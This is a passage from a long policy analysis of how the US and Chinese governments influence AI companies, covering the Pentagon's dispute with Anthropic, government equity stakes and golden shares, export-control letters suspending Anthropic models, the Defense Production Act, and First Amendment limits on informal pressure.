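On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

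Until a court changes the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's decision ended the designation under the narrower law but left this one in place. A week after her decision, Michael said the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

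A victory for Anthropic might not bring back much of the business. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one provider (Fortune, 2026). But the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, so the break was not complete.

### What other suppliers accepted

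At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) mentions OpenAI's agreement.

OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes," but said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published was weaker on weapons than Anthropic's ban. OpenAI's limit applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it could shrink if the policy changed. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

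OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had no comparable technical control over Claude Gov, so OpenAI may have conceded more in its written terms while keeping more control in practice. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater," but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was replacing Anthropic.

Less is public about the other two companies. According to press reports, xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline, and Google accepted similar wording in April. Google's agreement reportedly discouraged the same two uses but gave the company no veto over lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which comes close to letting the government decide what its own copy of the model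 will do. None of the publicly known terms required a company to change the model it sells to everyone else.

### Purchasing rules on a model's opinions

The Pentagon wanted to control how it could use a model. Other purchasing rules concern the answers a model gives. On July 23, 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

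- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a "dogma" to avoid.

The order applies to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Suppliers can comply partly by disclosing information such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

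The guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued that December mostly requires agencies to collect documents. They have to obtain a supplier's acceptable-use policy and basic information about how the model works, and give users a way to report bad answers. A company whose model was already fairly balanced could meet these requirements without retraining it.

There is no agreed test of neutrality. Suppose an agency's staff ask whether a minimum-wage rise destroys jobs, and the model answers that economists disagree and explains why. One official might call that answer balanced and another evasive. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the contract's neutrality terms and fails to fix the problem may have to pay for shutting down its system. A cautious company might therefore adjust its training for all its customers, because a model that handled political questions differently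 for one buyer would be awkward to build and harder to defend.

In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause for AI sold through its main purchasing programme. The draft included the neutrality principle and would have let the government use a system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have limited how far companies could make a system refuse requests because of the suppliers' own policies. These terms would have extended much of the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies.

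There is little evidence that these rules changed any public model. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, a few months after the order, and described efforts to make their models even-handed. The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but both companies had worked on the problem before, and they had a commercial reason to, because they sell to people across the political spectrum.

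### Who should set the limits?

The administration's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress can restrict what those forces do, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own rules, an officer might have to check several companies' policies before using a single system, and some of those policies could be stricter than any law Congress had passed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

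Anthropic replies that refusing to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. The Pentagon could still carry out any lawful operation with another company's model or with none. Anthropic also knew how Claude fails, which is relevant to deciding whether to let it fire weapons. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does, which was Amodei's concern about surveillance.

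Under both arguments, the Pentagon is free to end the contract, and Lin said so explicitly. The disagreement is over what it may do next. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude from contractors' defence work. That exclusion has a plausible security purpose, because a targeting system built by another company could contain a Claude model whose limits surprise its users.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity is much harder to defend. Under his post, a firm that made boots for the Army could not have used Claude for its payroll, even though that use would not have affected any military system. The ban would mainly have made refusal so expensive that a supplier had to sell on the government's terms, which amounts to government direction. Anthropic still refused, but trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process."

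## Can ownership, funding or industrial policy steer what gets built?

In most of the cases so far, officials dealt with models that companies had already built. A government that wants to influence the next model might get involved earlier, as a shareholder, funder or landlord.

This kind of influence is hard to observe because a company that signs an agreement with the Energy Department and then builds a tool for physicists may have planned that tool all along. The clearest evidence would be an agreement that requires the company to build, or keep making, something specific.

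### What rights come with a stake?

A share gives its owner part of a company's value and usually a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. The board chooses the chief executive and approves the largest plans. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can rarely win a vote alone, and a single director can read the board's papers and argue but can't give orders. A contract can add other rights, such as access to internal plans or a veto.

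A golden share gives its holder vetoes, however small the stake. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) write in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that the British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it had just privatised.

In the summer of 2025 the US government acquired a large passive stake in the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the Intel deal, and Cooley and colleagues reproduce U.S. Steel's summary of the golden share.

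| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% | One special share |
| Board seat | None | One director |
| Shareholder votes | Must follow the board's advice, with exceptions | The special share's consent rights matter instead |
| Vetoes | None | Cuts to promised investment, some plant closures, moving production or jobs abroad, buying American competitors, changing the name or headquarters |
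| Information rights | None | Full agreement not published |

Intel got about $8.9 billion for the shares, most of which the government had already promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, can vote against Intel's board only when a vote would breach the deal, damage Intel's relationship with the government or make it harder for Intel to keep its promises. Intel called the stake "passive ownership" in its announcement on Business Wire.

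One term does affect Intel's plans, because it gives the government warrants to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-making business falls below 51% within five years. If Intel's shares were at $100 by then, the government could buy $24 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, at the expense of other shareholders. Intel therefore has a strong reason to keep its factories, but the warrants don't affect which chips it designs.

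The grant that the stake replaced had imposed more conditions on Intel. A contract from November 2024 required the company to spend at least $35 billion on research and development in the United States over five years and limited its ability to sell the factory projects (Intel, 2024). In the share deal, the Commerce Department agreed to treat Intel's obligations under that contract as discharged as far as the law allowed, except those under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security. Intel (2025) reported an amendment to the contract five days later. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but gave up many of its formal conditions on what the company did.

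Intel still warned investors that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that the government had "substantial additional powers" over the laws affecting the company. But the government had those powers before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

### How the golden share kept a steel plant open

The U.S. Steel share is much smaller but gives the government more control. Trump required it before he would let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), the charter requires U.S. Steel to get written consent for the listed decisions from "Donald J. Trump" or his designee during his presidency, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. The White House told the news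 agency that the power belonged to whoever was president, which seems to conflict with that wording.

The government threatened to use its veto within three months of getting it. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop production there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive to say he wouldn't allow the halt and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). The company reversed its decision within days.

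A veto over closing a plant works much like an order to keep it running, so it counts as direction in the sense used earlier, although this case concerned a plant that already existed. The golden share doesn't let the president order a new kind of steel, but it does give him some influence over future projects. To win approval, Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel's facilities, and it now needs his consent to reduce its commitments.

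The director's seat also brought the government closer to the company's planning. In November 2025, Trump gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer and put another Commerce official in charge of the vetoes (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). U.S. Steel had described the seat as one for an "independent director," but the term evidently didn't require independence from the government.

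For an AI company, similar terms might require government consent to move training abroad or to cancel a major model. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of security problems. If it had needed permission, officials who wanted the model for their own agencies could have delayed the decision.

The government would need leverage to get a golden share. In the U.S. Steel sale, its leverage was the president's power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds after a review by a committee called CFIUS. Cooley and colleagues found nothing to prevent CFIUS from demanding a golden share in another foreign purchase. Officials would lack this leverage over an AI company with no foreign buyer, though a large foreign investment might provide it.

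A government can also use a stake to get something new built. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The company agreed to build a second American magnet factory, and the department promised to buy the factory's output for ten years. The purchase promise probably mattered more than the shares, because it gave the company a reason to build.

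### The proposal for a public stake in OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Three people familiar with the matter told NOTUS that officials had since held preliminary talks with major AI companies, mostly about the companies giving up shares voluntarily. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic wasn't discussing equity with the administration.

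In June 2026 Trump said the idea "could be a beautiful thing," according to the headline of Axios' *Trump* (2026), and people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. On July 2 the Financial Times reported a proposal for each leading American AI company to put 5% of its shares into a single government vehicle. OpenAI's share would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The model for the proposal was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

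A week later Altman told CNBC that there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports, according to Smillie, who didn't specify what he thought was wrong. He may have been disputing the 5% figure or the suggestion that OpenAI had made a formal offer. The general idea is well attested, because OpenAI itself had called for a public wealth fund in April. The size and terms of any stake are much less certain. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cited a source who called the talks "very preliminary" and noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

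None of these accounts described a government right to choose OpenAI's projects. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that a stake might let the White House regulate the companies' research more actively, but that it was unclear whether officials would ask for vetoes like those at U.S. Steel. Without votes, vetoes or a board seat, the stake would mainly have given the public a share of the profits.

The proposed stake could also have made the government more reluctant to restrain OpenAI. At the March valuation, a delay that cut the company's value by 2% would have cost a public fund with a 5% stake about $850 million on paper. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, told NOTUS that officials might become less willing to impose safety rules that reduced the value of the government's investment. The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion, because the reports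 appeared just after the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the proposal was a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a stake for the opposite reason, to give the public control. Roll Call (2026) reported that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public and push for ones that helped, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also called for equal representation on each company's board.

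A government with half the votes and half the board could stop almost any major project and bargain over what replaced it. It would still depend on the company's engineers to tell it what was possible. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

Public stakes in AI companies were still under discussion in late August, when Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund might simply protect the companies from regulation and competition. If so, the companies would gain influence over the government. No agreement for a public stake in OpenAI or Anthropic has been disclosed.

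### National laboratories, land and electricity

The government also has things that AI companies want and can't easily buy, such as secret expertise, scientific data and large sites with power lines. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research. The department is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data with AI models, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology. In December it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

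The order sets scientific problems for the government to work on but does not determine which models companies build next. Google offered laboratory scientists early access to its research tools, and Anthropic planned AI agents and software to connect Claude to laboratory instruments. These products are made with a government customer in mind, but they build on models the companies were developing anyway, and the public announcements did not require any company to train a particular frontier model.

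The laboratories may have had a clearer effect on safeguards. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. It had developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Anthropic could hardly have built it as well without the agency, because much of what makes an answer dangerous is secret. Both sides wanted the classifier, and neither reported any pressure.

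After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic pledged staff and computing power to shared government priorities. This goes a little further, because officials may now influence what the new teams study. But Anthropic made this work part of joint research on AI security and didn't promise any particular product.

In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards, on its own initiative, by moving people from other teams. It changed its priorities in this way before the export order, although it was already working closely with officials on the new review process.

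Land and electricity affect where companies build data centres and how soon. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres and power plants. Biden's January 2025 order, which planned to lease federal land for the same purpose, also called for evaluating the national security implications of models developed there, but Trump revoked it in July 2025. A lease with such a term would have given officials an early view of a model and potentially some influence over it. Without the term, the government has little direct influence over the models, though a company that waits an extra year for electricity may have to train a smaller model or delay training.

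Chips show more clearly how policy can change a design. Nvidia created the H20, a weaker AI chip for Chinese customers, to comply with American export limits. Those limits largely determined how powerful the chip could be, although officials hadn't ordered Nvidia to make it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia also agreed in 2025 to give the government 15% of its revenue from China chip sales in exchange for export licences. The deal gave the government a share of H20 revenue but no further say in the chip's design.

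### China's shares and DeepSeek's chips

Chinese state bodies also hold golden shares in technology companies. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the director had a say in the subsidiary's strategy, its investments and the control of content. Another state-backed investor took 1% of a subsidiary in Alibaba's media business.

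These rights are broad enough to affect a company's product plans. But the known examples mostly concern news and video, and there is no public record of a state director choosing what an AI model should be able to do. China also makes companies register public AI services, which gives officials a separate way to influence them.

The best-known claim of Chinese government influence on an AI company's roadmap concerns DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2, the successor to its R1 model, on the Huawei chips but had persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. According to the newspaper's sources, these problems were the main reason R2 missed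 a planned launch in May, though slow work on its training data also contributed.

This account is plausible but rests mainly on one newspaper's anonymous sources. DeepSeek had never publicly announced a May launch. "Encouraged" could mean anything from a friendly suggestion to a warning, and the report described no penalty for refusing. If the account is right, officials influenced which chips DeepSeek used and unintentionally delayed a model they presumably wanted to succeed.

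DeepSeek's later releases are consistent with parts of this account. In August 2025 it released V3.1 instead of R2 and said the model used a number format designed for upcoming Chinese chips. When it previewed V4 in April 2026, the model could run on Huawei's chips. So DeepSeek did work to support Chinese hardware, but it also had a commercial reason to, since American export controls could cut off its Nvidia supply at any time.

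Running a model on Huawei's chips is also much easier than training one on them. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export ban. American officials have an interest in showing that Chinese companies depend on smuggled chips, but if the claim is true, DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia's chips a year after Chinese officials had encouraged it to switch to Huawei's.

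Beijing has been firmer with projects it funds. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that those in the early stages of construction had to remove foreign ones. This condition of funding affected which hardware Chinese developers had to design for, but left them free to decide what their models would do.

### Which cases show direction?

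Among these cases, the clearest examples of governments directing companies come from outside AI. Officials made U.S. Steel keep a plant running, and the Defense Department's deal with MP Materials called for a new factory. China's rule on state-funded data centres is the nearest equivalent in AI, but it concerns hardware. DeepSeek's reported switch may have been a response to pressure, but the evidence is too weak to say it was ordered. The Genesis agreements and Anthropic's research pledge covered work that both the government and the companies wanted, though Anthropic made its pledge while trying to get its models back on sale. The OpenAI stake, as reported, would have shared profits and left the company's managers in charge of the roadmap.

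Part of the reason may be practical. An official can name a steel plant or a brand of chip and check whether a company has complied. Specifying a frontier model two years ahead is much harder, because even its developers don't know exactly what it will be able to do.

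## What do the laws allow, and what do they forbid?

No US statute requires a company to get government approval before it releases an AI model. In May 2026, when the White House was reportedly planning to vet new models, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* why the executive branch lacked clear authority to make vetting compulsory, and Congress has not passed a law granting that authority. A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), but it has not become law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model.

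American officials have therefore relied on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, mainly to control exports and to supply the military. Those laws give them a lot of power over who can use a finished model and much less over what a company builds.

### Can a company export a model that stays on its servers?

The main legal question about the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June was whether letting someone in another country use a model over the internet counts as an export. When an engineer in Toronto uses Claude, for example, the engineer sends a request and gets an answer back, but the model's weights stay on the servers that run it.

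The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. These cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop or use controlled items. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't treat lawful permanent residents as foreigners. The June order would therefore have covered an Anthropic engineer on a work visa, but not a colleague with a green card.

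Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described three things that Commerce might claim to control:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, perhaps including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** An answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. That wouldn't justify cutting off a foreigner who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless officials could show that the model's filters don't work.
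- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest claim and the hardest to defend. The government has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access.

After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the order's legal basis. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered any use and applied to every foreign national. Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a power to put "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

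The essay doubted that answering a prompt "releases" a model. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, because access alone doesn't reveal how the technology works. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

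Commerce's argument has another problem, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving its technology, Anthropic could say it had already released that technology to hundreds of millions of people. If it doesn't, there was no export to control.

Some lawyers sided with the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* called the government's case "persuasive", because when officials fear a leak of dangerous abilities, it is sensible to stop access before settling the technical dispute. Rozenshtein, whom Lawfare has also listed as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. The argument for treating all use as an export looks weak, but no court has ruled on it.

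### A letter to one company

Agencies usually make a rule by publishing a draft, taking comments and then applying the final version to everyone. The Commerce Department can bypass this process with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once. Officials had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

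This speed would be useful if foreign attackers were using a model to break into hospitals, since a public rule could take months. But officials can send the letter just as quickly on poor evidence, and it doesn't bind a competitor with a similar model. A company would be reckless to ignore the letter while arguing about what it means, because wilful violations of the export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

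Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from that review. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded Commerce's powers, but it would have had trouble bringing the simpler claim that officials had overreacted to a minor flaw.

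Past administrations had restrained themselves in this area. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, says in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about American businesses. This was a policy choice that the next administration was free to change.

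### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title III lets the government help companies expand production with loans, subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII includes a power to demand information.

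A priority order suits a shortage well. If Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone during a war, the Pentagon could order it to answer military requests first. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to get Claude without Anthropic's limits, but it is much less clear that the Pentagon could have done so.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the act's reach depends on what the government demands. If officials want the same model without the contract's two bans, they can say they are buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic can say that it has never sold Claude on those terms, so this is a new product. If officials want the company to retrain Claude to refuse less, Anthropic's argument becomes stronger. The government could point out that the act defines "services" to include developing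 critical technology, but courts often expect Congress to grant a power this important explicitly.

The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders would also help Anthropic, because they let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic had sold to the Pentagon with both bans in place for about two years, so they look like part of its regular terms. Officials could rewrite those rules, but not the act itself.

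Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act has no precedent. Joel Dodge, an expert on the act, told Air Force Times (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*) that the government had never used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described the threat as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, because it aimed to make a private company redesign its product's safety features. Hegseth chose the supply-chain risk designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the act allowed what he had threatened.

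The act also has firm limits. The 1950 version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so officials can't use the act to seize a model's weights. Before controlling the general distribution of a product to civilians, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military's needs can't otherwise be met without serious hardship to the civilian market. It would be hard to call a model scarce when the company can copy it in minutes, although the chips that run it may be scarce.

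The US government has come closest to companies' development plans by using its power to demand information. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Companies had to describe their planned training, how they would protect the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. They didn't need approval, but officials would have learned about a model before it existed. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, but another president could probably issue a similar one as long as the act remains in force.

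It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act is still fully in force, because most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Trump signed a stopgap spending law on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026), and the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to December 11. In October the administration announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries, which is consistent with the act still being in force (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Unless Congress acts again, the powers to give priority orders and demand information will expire within days. They also lapsed in October and November 2025. A few provisions never expire, including the one that authorizes reviews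 of foreign takeovers (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*).

A House bill would renew the act until 2031 and allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The limit may not be very strict, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

### When does a request become coercion?

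Officials don't need a statute to ask a company for something. They can praise, criticise and try to persuade. But under the First Amendment, they can't use threats to suppress speech that they couldn't ban directly. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure "jawboning". Creeley, the legal director of the free-speech group FIRE, told a Senate committee that officials of both parties do it.

The Supreme Court set the basic rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it thought unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but the Court found its system unconstitutional. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship'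 6 Decades Ago* (2026) emphasises that an agency without enforcement powers can act unconstitutionally if its suggestions amount to commands.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) gave courts more guidance. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they helped her campaign against gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could continue its lawsuit. A plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges can consider:

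- the official's words and tone;
- whether the official has power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, two states and several social media users claimed that the Biden administration had made platforms remove posts about subjects such as COVID-19. The Court held 6–3 that the plaintiffs couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown that particular officials had caused particular removals. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often done so before officials got involved. The Court therefore didn't decide whether officials had coerced the platforms.

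Lower courts still disagree about which kinds of government pressure count as informal censorship. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) argues that *Vullo* should end this deep division.

### Did the White House coerce OpenAI?

The two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 can't license a model or fine a company. Under *Bantam Books*, lacking those powers isn't a complete defence against a claim of coercion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also soon joined the discussions. He had power over OpenAI because his department could have sent it the same kind of letter it had sent Anthropic.

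Nobody has reported an explicit threat, so OpenAI would have to argue that it reasonably understood one from the context, especially the order against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and sent the order only after the company refused. If he is right, OpenAI had just seen a competitor receive an order for refusing a request. McGuire told Schneider that the administration's voluntary regime was "obviously kind of mandatory", and he expected other companies to worry about receiving a letter too.

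Some evidence points the other way. Officials reportedly had no plans in mid-June to apply export controls to other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. After the restrictions ended, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had never needed permission. OpenAI also seems to have found the request tolerable. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company was unhappy but expected the approval process to be temporary, according to a person familiar with its thinking. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Miami Herald), which suggests that he didn't expect to overrule officials on individual customers.

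A judge could reasonably let a claim of implied pressure go forward on these facts, but it would be harder to show that officials meant to suppress speech. They said they were worried about cyberattacks, and there is no sign that they disliked GPT-5.6's opinions. *Vullo* would help a company much more if officials had threatened it over a chatbot's answers about a president, the situation Platformer discusses in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025).

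A customer left out of the preview might not be able to prove that officials caused the exclusion, because OpenAI was already considering a release in stages. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had the same problem. OpenAI could more easily show that the request was aimed at it, but it would have to argue that releasing a model is speech, since the coercion cases protect speech rather than business decisions in general.

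### Is an AI model speech?

The idea that software is speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption programs much like weapons and required a licence to export them. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no proper review by a court.

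That ruling has little formal authority, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court noted that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, so the government can regulate those functions if it has a strong enough reason and restricts no more speech than necessary.

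The *Bernstein* panel's objections to official discretion apply rather well to the Fable 5 letter, which had no published standard or deadline and was largely exempt from ordinary court review. The argument that the product is speech fits a hosted model less well. Bernstein wanted to publish code for people to read, but a hosted model's customers never see its code or weights, and nobody can read weights as an explanation of an idea. A company that publishes its weights has a better claim, because researchers study and modify them, but accepting that claim would still take the courts beyond the encryption cases.

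The model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, because they are text that people read and the amendment also protects the right to receive information. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech, or whose speech they would be. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she wasn't ready to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech at that stage of the case. Even if answers are speech, the government would have a much stronger reason to restrict working attack code than an essay on tax policy.

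The law behind most economic sanctions bars the government from controlling "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review notes that the export law has no equivalent clause. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to Fable 5, nevertheless used the informational-materials argument when it sued the government.

### Why don't companies sue?

Legion, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued the US on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It employed developers in Canada and had been building Fable 5 into its products. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had gone beyond the export laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026) and that no existing export category covered cloud-hosted models (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

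Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Courts sometimes hear disputes that end too quickly to litigate but are likely to happen again. Legion could have argued that its case qualified, since Commerce had kept the right to restore the controls. But a small company has little reason to pay for a test case once it has its software back.

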